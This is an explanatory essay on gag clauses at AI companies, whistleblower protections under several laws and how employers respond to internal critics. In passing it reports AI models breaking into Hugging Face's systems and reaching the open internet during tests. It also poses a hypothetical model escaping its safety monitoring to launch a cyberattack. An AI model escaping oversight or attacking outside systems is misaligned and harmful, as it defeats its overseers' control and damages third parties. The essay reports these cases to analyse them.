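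The agreement stayed hidden because the people who had signed it were barred from mentioning it. Kokotajlo could talk about it, and Piper published her report six days after his comment. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which he said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it.

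Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that put former employees' equity at risk, as Gizmodo reported. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman had therefore approved the terms he was apologising for, but he may have signed without reading closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he lied.

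OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It also promised to remove the ban on criticizing the company from its standard exit papers and to release former employees who had already agreed to it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them.

Kokotajlo almost certainly kept his equity, although AIWI's timeline says he "forfeited" it, which is what he believed on 11 May. OpenAI's later promise covered people who had refused to sign, and the company said it had never cancelled anyone's units. The evidence for this is the company's word, and AIWI quotes no confirmation from Kokotajlo. Vox reported that OpenAI's documents let it block former employees from selling their units, so he may also have had trouble turning his into cash. He expected to lose the money when he refused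 to sign, which is strong evidence of how much he valued being free to speak.

It is harder to tell how many others OpenAI released. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, and AIWI counts five who have said publicly that the company released them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, borrows an idea from internet companies that expected secret government demands for their customers' data. Such a company could state on its website that it had never received a demand, and delete the statement if it did. If former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI say so, the silence of the others is some evidence that they are still bound.

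This silence is weak evidence about most of the 500, who may have had no reason to announce anything. The evidence is stronger when someone who often comments on OpenAI won't answer a direct question about whether she is free to criticise it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven of the signatories had left OpenAI and four still worked there. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable while governments did not, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in Engadget,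 *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*).

The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously, although the company had just promised to drop its clause, so they evidently feared something besides the contract. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. He still leads a research team there, and two of the former OpenAI employees who signed by name, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. This is mild evidence against blacklisting, though a rival may be more willing than most employers to hire OpenAI's critics.

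The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
- They would create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against employees who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed.

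Companies have made the most progress on agreements that forbid criticism. After OpenAI's reversal, LessWrong users pointed out similar terms in Anthropic's standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July 2024 that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June and would not enforce them. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so.

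The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies on whether they have said publicly that their agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 ratings, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. Because the ratings depend on public statements, they don't show whether a company's contracts contain a ban. About nine months after Google received its 7, some of its British researchers discovered that they had promised never to criticise the company.

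OpenAI has had a 24-hour hotline for anonymous reports since April 2024, two months before the letter. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, and in January 2026 it was still the only major AI company to have published such a policy in full. The policy forbids retaliation and says that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI objects that the promise may not be legally binding, and that it is unclear how independent the people who handle complaints are from executives and company lawyers. The hotline also falls short of the letter's request, because employees have to trust the company's assurance that their reports are anonymous.

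An open culture is hard to measure. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that AI might kill everyone and kept working at Anthropic. That is a good sign for the company, but one incident is little evidence of how it would treat a less prominent employee.

AIWI's account records no company that has agreed to let employees publish confidential information when other channels fail. Companies can fairly object that each employee would decide whether the channels had failed, so one could publish even if most colleagues thought it a mistake (the unilateralist's curse). But the signatories asked for this freedom only as a last resort, and employees would have much less reason to publish if their company gave them an anonymous route to a competent regulator.

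### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said she was in principle not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, but spoke anyway because people needed to know and because she thought that "talking about facts is not criticising" (BBC, republished by Kahawatungu as *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military*). This may not be a safe defence, since a true statement can damage a company's reputation as much as an opinion can.

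Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the same military work, posted the clause on X that day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, the reports that the law shields from retaliation. Kirsch has said he formally complained about the clause in September and nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

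After Liguori's interview, other British staff checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and a few posted an emoji that read "1984". Some had apparently not known about the ban until then, so it can't have kept them quiet before, but learning about it gave them a new reason to be careful.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the clause no longer applies after they leave. They still may not disparage the company while they work there. Google did not change older contracts or say whether it would. Current employees told the Washington Post that it should, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

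A promise not to use a clause is weaker than deleting it, as Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out. The executive's assurance still has some value, because Google would look very bad if it sued a former researcher after making that promise. But later managers might feel less bound by a message to staff than by an amended contract, and someone who left years ago may never have seen the message. OpenAI went further in 2024 and wrote to former employees to release them. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by doing the same.

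The two companies also asked for silence at different times. OpenAI's employees could refuse when they left, but they risked losing their equity. Kirsch had accepted his ban two years before he resigned, so he could not decline it once he knew what he wanted to say.

### Why an unenforceable clause can silence people

A British court might well refuse to enforce the DeepMind clause against a whistleblower, because a statute voids contract terms to the extent that they would prevent protected disclosures. One employee told the Washington Post that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may just as easily have copied old wording without much thought, but the clause could frighten people either way.

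Suppose a former researcher in the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that her old company will sue her if she gives a critical interview. If it did, she would spend $200,000 on her defense, which she couldn't recover even if she won, and have a 5% chance of losing another $2 million. The expected cost of the interview is therefore 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. Even if she were certain to win, it would be $20,000. She would have to pay all of this herself, though the public may benefit a great deal from what she says.

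OpenAI's terms put even more pressure on employees because the company controlled their equity and didn't have to sue anyone. A former employee who thought the agreement was invalid might have had to take OpenAI to court to get her equity back. She could reasonably have argued that each side of a contract normally has to give something, and that OpenAI was offering only what she had already earned. The company could have replied that she had agreed to sign a release when she accepted the equity. Nobody could be sure which side would win, and an employee had seven days to decide whether to sign.

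Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) found that American workers who had signed non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival, were less likely to move to a competitor even in states whose courts don't enforce such clauses. A void ban on criticising an employer could deter people at least as much, because a critic usually gains less personally from taking the risk than someone who changes jobs.

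A ban can also deter speech it doesn't cover. A researcher who isn't sure whether a technical talk about a model's failures counts as disparagement may cancel it to be safe. If the agreement is secret, she can't ask former colleagues whether the company has ever enforced it.

The British government plans to restrict confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, but only where they cover harassment, discrimination or an employer's response to either, according to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026). An employee who wants to warn about a dangerous model would need a different exception.

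### What employers can reasonably protect

Employers have a strong case for confidentiality. A frontier AI company may spend billions of dollars on methods that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes. Some of its secrets are dangerous as well as valuable. Confidentiality also protects frank discussion. Researchers who expect their half-formed doubts to appear in a newspaper will keep them from colleagues. The letter's signatories accepted that employees should protect trade secrets.

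A company can limit the risk to its secrets without controlling what people say about it. Google DeepMind's non-compete terms, for example, delay a researcher's move to a rival but don't stop her from criticising the company. Google defended the terms as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

The case for banning criticism is much weaker. Confidentiality agreements already cover secrets, and a company can sue over false statements of fact that damage its reputation. A non-disparagement clause mainly adds the power to stop true statements and honest opinions that reveal nothing confidential.

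An employer can reply that people trust former insiders too readily. Spider's Web notes that an employee who criticises her company may have misjudged the risk, may not know the whole context, or may simply object to a lawful business decision. The company may also be unable to answer her without revealing its own secrets. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for its AI to be used safely in classified military work, and Google could hardly publish the classified details to prove him wrong. This is a real disadvantage, but the company could show the evidence to an auditor or official with the right clearance instead of requiring everyone who ever worked there to stay silent for life.

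A ban on criticism is easiest to defend when it helps settle a personal dispute. If Nadia quarrels with her manager over a bonus, the company might offer her $50,000 to drop the matter if both sides agree not to criticize each other for two years. She can take legal advice, and if she refuses, she loses nothing she already has. But the agreement should still leave her free to talk about the system's safety, because the people who live near the transformers had no say in it.

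## What does the law protect?

A former researcher who has promised silence may still be free to warn somebody, because several laws override such promises for certain reports. Each law protects only certain people who report on certain subjects to certain recipients, and none protects criticism as such. A researcher who doesn't meet all three conditions can lose her protection even if everything she says is true.

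| Rules | Who is covered | Subjects | Recipients | Belief required | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; no contractors; no mention of former employees | Catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause | Court orders, legal fees |
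| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, neglected dangers, security flaws | Congress, Justice Department, employer | Reasonable belief | Job back, double back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer, public authorities; sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds | Compensation and interim relief in national courts |
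| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Current and former workers, many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, lawyer, listed regulators; sometimes the press | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest | Compensation without an upper limit |
| US securities rules | Anyone, for the ban on gagging; mainly employees, for retaliation | Possible breaches of securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Reasonable belief, for retaliation claims | SEC fines on the company; job back, double back pay |

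### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Companies rarely publish how many operations they used, so an employee may not know whether the law covers her employer. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the threshold in late January 2026.

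SB 53's main advance is protecting some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for the people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared were still legal.

The danger has to be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Institute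 for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a person ordered the model to carry out, whatever its scale.

Only a "covered employee" may report such a danger under SB 53, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and some thefts of a model. Courts might read the definition to include anyone in safety or information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether Jacob Coxon, who had been in safety research for only a week when he resigned, would have qualified. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but legislators removed them in September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion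 of Whistleblower Protections*. The article also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry.

The law does not mention former employees. Someone who reports a danger and is then dismissed clearly has a claim, but someone who first speaks after resigning may not. She has a better argument against an exit agreement that forbids her to report. A developer may not "enter into" a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report, and a researcher who signs an exit agreement on her last day is still an employee when she signs.

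Employees in other jobs can rely on an older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which lets any employee report a breach of the law to the government. SB 53 expanded what they can report by giving companies new duties. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An engineer who knows that her company skipped a test it had promised can report that without showing that anyone is in danger.

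If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also intervene before the trial, and must consider whether the dismissal will frighten her colleagues. But the law does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The exclusion of outside evaluators matters at OpenAI. Three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

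The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to the company, though Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for leaving the available damages unclear.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she reports an honest hunch and the company discovers who she is, the law may not protect her.

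It is also unclear what a report would achieve. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous project breaks no law. Starting in January 2027, he must publish anonymised information about the reports his office has reviewed, so there are no public figures yet on how many employees have used the law.

### The federal bill and the threat to state law

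The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would explicitly protect former employees and contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The protection would cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, with no minimum number of deaths. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employer as possible recipients of these reports.

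*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two groups have written in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's was probably one of them. His bill was still pending on 5 November and had not become law by the beginning of December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

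Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could displace the state laws. Introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, it would set national rules on transparency, incident reports and outside audits. The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's co-author, said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a broad enough preemption clause could remove its whistleblower provisions too.

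Employees wouldn't necessarily be worse off if the FRONTIER Act overrode state laws. The U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft behind the act, put whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as its transparency rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has been rewriting the act to override only state laws that are less strict. That test may be hard to apply to a law like SB 53, which could be stricter than the federal rules on what companies must publish but weaker on who may report them.

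General whistleblower laws are more likely to survive because they don't regulate AI. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal and state law, so it could protect Californians who report a company that broke the new federal rules. New York's general law goes further, protecting former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person.

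### The European directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who have left their jobs much better than SB 53 does. It expressly covers information acquired in a job that has since ended. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report, and it counts industry-wide blacklisting as retaliation. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act.

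The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had opened an online reporting channel the previous November. Insiders can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer the office's follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. For the first eight months the channel offered confidentiality, but the directive did not yet protect people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act.

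A report must concern a breach of EU law or a reasonable suspicion that one is very likely to happen. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. A researcher whose company skips the evaluation can report that. Her position is weaker if the company has done everything the Act requires but she still thinks the model is dangerous.

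A researcher may go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. If she reasonably believes she has to reveal a secret to expose a breach of the law, she isn't liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and no contract can take this right away. But national courts enforce these rights, so they give little protection to a researcher in San Francisco whose former employer sues her in California.

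### British law and section 43J

Britain is outside the directive and relies on the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43J of that Act makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. A former Google DeepMind researcher can therefore ignore the company's lifetime clause when she makes a protected disclosure, but section 43J does not help her if she only says that Google's military contracts are immoral.

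To qualify, a disclosure must contain information that the researcher reasonably believes tends to show one of several listed wrongs, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to somebody's health or safety. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A future wrong counts if it is "likely", which an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penson* (2003) took to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% could still meet this test, because the Act requires only that someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, and people who face a 5% chance of death are already in danger.

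The conditions for protection become stricter as the audience gets wider. A worker can quite freely tell her employer, or tell her lawyer to get advice. She can go to a regulator on an official list if she reasonably believes that the matter is within its remit and that what she says is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator to put on that list. Before she talks to a newspaper, she must normally have told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. She also must not act for personal gain, and a tribunal has to find her decision reasonable.

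Former workers can make protected disclosures, as an appeal tribunal confirmed in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013). However, a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime. A researcher who reveals classified details of military work could be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Acts, and section 43J would not protect her.

### American securities rules

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder an individual from telling the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Because the rule protects "an individual", it covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It also binds private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any reward for reporting to the commission.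 In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the rule.

Only the SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17, so an employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on other laws. Under the Dodd-Frank Act she can get her job back with double back pay, but only if she reported to the SEC first, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects people who report to a manager, a federal agency or Congress, but it mainly covers listed companies and their contractors. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026.

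The SEC also pays for information. If an original tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The Legal 500 notes that Grassley's bill offers no such reward.

### Is "it cannot work" a protected warning?

All of these rules cover danger, unlawful conduct or both, and a project that merely fails is neither dangerous nor unlawful. SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, so if investors lose $2 billion because a company's method never worked, their loss does not make the failure a catastrophe under the Act. The British list of wrongs does not include futile projects either.

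The law makes an exception for public money. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants who report waste, and a similar law protects employees of federal contractors who report "gross waste" of federal funds. A researcher on a government AI contract could therefore object that the project was hopeless without alleging fraud or a danger to the public. But predicting failure would not be enough, because the US Merit Systems Protection Board defines gross waste as spending that is more than debatable and far out of proportion to the expected benefit. Had the law existed in 1985, Commander Offutt could have replied that the value of missile defence was still debatable.

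Anyone else has to show that the failed project involves something the law covers. An objection can become a claim of danger if people will rely on the system, as Nadia's power companies did when they cut back their inspections. It can also become a claim of fraud if the company has told investors or customers something it knows to be false.

Some objections qualify under SB 53 for a related reason. If a company announces that it can keep its next model under control, but its researchers know that every method they have tried has failed, the announcement may be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. An employee who knows only that the methods have failed could then report a breach of the law. The company would reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 exempts such statements under an amendment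 listed in a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

Fraud is harder to prove than failure, because a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong is normally not fraud. A chief executive can promise superintelligence by 2028 with little legal risk if she believes it. Falsely reporting a test result is riskier, because other people can check it. A researcher who wants legal protection should therefore focus more on what the company said it had already achieved than on what it predicted.

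### Nira Schwartz's case against TRW

Nira Schwartz pursued this route to its conclusion. She joined TRW in 1995 to work on software for a "kill vehicle", a device meant to destroy a warhead in space by crashing into it. The software had to use data from the vehicle's infrared sensor to distinguish the warhead from decoys. Schwartz tested TRW's programs and concluded that they could not do this reliably. She said that her superiors refused to tell the government or Boeing, the lead contractor, and dismissed her when she persisted. TRW denied deceiving anyone.

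In April 1996 Schwartz sued TRW under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, someone who has knowingly cheated it. The defendant may have to pay three times the government's loss, and the person who sued receives a share. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest error. So Schwartz had to show that TRW knew, or recklessly ignored, that its claims about the software were false, not just that the software failed.

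The experts who examined TRW's work disagreed. In 1998, a team that included scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed the software using data from a 1997 flight test, in which a sensor had observed a mock warhead and decoys. The team judged the software favourably, but it assumed that the Pentagon knew in advance what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like. Parnas had said nobody could know this.

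Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, studied the team's report and told the White House in 2000 that it was misleading. He argued that the sensor's data gave no reliable way to tell the objects apart, and that the analysis had succeeded only by leaving out inconvenient data. In 2002 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that the team had not processed the raw data itself. The team's review therefore could not show whether the software had worked in the test.

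The auditors also found that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the main limitations of the flight test to the government. The disclosure didn't show that the software worked, but it hurt Schwartz's case. It is hard to prove that a company cheated a customer who knew about the problem, so she might have lost even if she was right about the engineering.

No court ever ruled on her claims. The Justice Department chose in 1999 not to join her lawsuit, and she continued without it. The government later told the judge that a trial would expose state secrets, and in 2003 the court dismissed the case. By then the Pentagon had chosen a rival kill vehicle built by Raytheon, so the country's defence would no longer depend on TRW's program.

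The dismissal shows that a fraud suit is a weak option when the work is secret. The government was both the alleged victim and the party that kept the evidence out of court. A researcher who leaves an AI company over a classified military contract could face the same obstacle. SB 53 would give her little help. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

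### False claims about AI

Commercial products raise fewer problems of secrecy. According to The Legal 500, the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers over "AI washing", the term regulators use for exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI.

The case of Nate, a shopping app, is closer to a feasibility objection. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $40 million by telling them that the app's AI could complete online purchases without human help. Prosecutors said that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand.

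The authorities did not publicly credit an insider with reporting Saniger. The Information, a technology news site, had written about the manual purchases in 2022. Prosecutors say Saniger called the automation rate a trade secret, but employees who knew it could lawfully have reported it to the SEC years earlier. Rule 21F-17 would have barred him from using a confidentiality agreement to stop them.

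### Two researchers who have left

Suppose Ravi trained models at a frontier AI company in California, and Elena, on another team, tested whether its safety monitoring worked. Both resigned in September 2026 and took no documents with them.

Ravi thinks the company's method will never produce the automated scientist it has promised. If the company has told its investors about the disappointing results, whistleblower laws probably won't protect him. He can say he expects the project to fail, unless he signed a non-disparagement clause, but the company could sue him for describing its unpublished experiments. His position would be much the same in London or Berlin.

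Suppose the company told investors that its system had reproduced 40 of 50 published experiments, but Ravi knows that it reproduced 12 and that staff did the rest by hand. He can report this to the SEC even though he has left. He should describe the 12 experiments and say who knew about them. The SEC can check those details but can do little with his view of the method's prospects, so he should keep that separate.

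If the company used the same claim to win a $30 million federal contract, Ravi could also sue under the False Claims Act. If the system was worthless to the government, the company might have to pay $90 million. Ravi would receive 25% to 30% of that, or $22.5 million to $27 million, if he won without the Justice Department's help. He would have to file the lawsuit in secret and keep quiet about it while the department decided whether to join, which can take years; Schwartz waited almost three. Having to keep quiet for that long may be a serious drawback for someone whose main aim is to warn the public.

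Elena fears that the company's next model will escape its monitoring and carry out a cyberattack that causes billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 describes this sort of danger, and she was almost certainly a covered employee until she resigned. She no longer has a job to lose, so she mainly needs protection from a lawsuit. It is unclear whether SB 53 would protect her from one if she reported the danger now. She would have been safer if she had written to the attorney general before she left.

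She has a stronger case if the company published a report saying that its monitoring caught every escape attempt in testing, when she saw it miss eight out of 100. That may be a false statement about catastrophic risk, which would breach the law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone, including a former employee, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach. If the company offers the model in Europe, she can also report to the AI Office, though the directive would be hard to enforce from California.

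If she gives the confidential test results to a newspaper instead, SB 53 will not protect her, even if they are accurate. A former colleague from the London office would have a better chance of protection. If he had already raised the problem with the company and it had done nothing, he could give the results to the newspaper and ask a tribunal to find that he had acted reasonably.

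## How do organisations respond to internal critics?

The laws against retaliation matter only when an employer retaliates, and many don't. In a 2013 survey of American workers by the Ethics Resource Center, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The survey covered ordinary workplaces and relied on self-reports, so it is only a rough guide to AI companies. Organisations can also ignore critics, reassign them, concede their points or set up a channel for future objections. OpenAI has done all of these and has also dismissed critics.

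### Ignoring a warning

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new safeguards. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

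The company has since published evidence that supports the two critics' concerns. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted in August that one of its teams had noticed models reaching the open internet by 26 May, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In October it said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when tested on a replay of events, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). That test probably overstates how well the monitors work, because people who build them after an attack know what to look for.

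The executives read and answered the emails, so "overruled" describes their response better than "ignored". Researchers who study software projects count both as the "deaf effect", in which a decision-maker does not hear, ignores or overrules a report of trouble and continues the project. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey described it in 2001 after interviewing auditors whose warnings about failing projects had no effect. The deaf effect differs from the mum effect, in which people withhold bad news from their superiors.

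Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) studied the deaf effect in a laboratory. Participants played a manager in charge of a software project, read a warning that it was in serious trouble, and said how willing they were to continue. The researchers varied the messenger's credibility. When the messenger was credible, participants found the warning more relevant, saw more risk and were less willing to continue. A later experiment by Lee, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2014) also varied whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job, and participants gave warnings more weight when it was.

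Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found that managers were more likely to act on bad news from an auditor they saw as a collaborative partner than from one they saw as an opponent. Trusting a credible source more is reasonable, but a hostile auditor can be just as right about the software as a friendly one.

The participants in such experiments risk nothing by being wrong, so the results do not show how often real managers behave this way. They do suggest that if a researcher has criticised her company in public, her managers may treat her next technical warning as an attack. They also suggest that a company should make it somebody's job to deliver bad news.

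### Reassigning the critics

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other. OpenAI closed the team that Friday and moved some of its members to other groups, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. The company described this as integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts", as quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

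Leike gave his reasons the same day. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, but he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wanted more work on security, monitoring, safety and the effects on society. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman answered that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

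Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. That August, Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety efforts across the company. That promise is much easier to keep, because a company can count product safety work it would have done anyway.

Spreading safety researchers among other teams can be sensible, since it puts them closer to the people who build the models, but it also removes the manager whose main job is to secure resources for them. Leike resigned before the company closed his team, so the closure can't have been his reason for leaving, though his departure may have been one of the reasons for the closure. Members who had hoped to continue his argument from inside lost their leaders and their team within a week.

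### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, says the company fired her in December 2020, while Google says she resigned. She had written a paper with Emily Bender and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which criticised large language models for their energy use, the biases in their training data, and the ease with which readers mistake their fluent text for understanding. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.

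Gebru said nobody would tell her who had objected to the paper or let her answer them properly. She set conditions for taking her name off it, including an explanation of the review, and wrote that if Google could not meet them she would agree a leaving date after her holiday. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. It also complained about an email in which she had told an internal group for women and their allies that the company's diversity work was pointless.

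Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account of Timnit Gebru's departure. He said her team had submitted the paper for approval a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that she had made demands and threatened to leave, and that Google had respected her decision.

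Gebru and Google mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about whether she resigned or was dismissed. Gebru had mentioned a leaving date, which gave Google an opening to call it a resignation. But she had not chosen a date, and Google decided that she would go that day, so "dismissed" is the more accurate word. Dean's criticism of the paper may have been fair, since most papers omit something, but it is less clear that Google applied its usual standard. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

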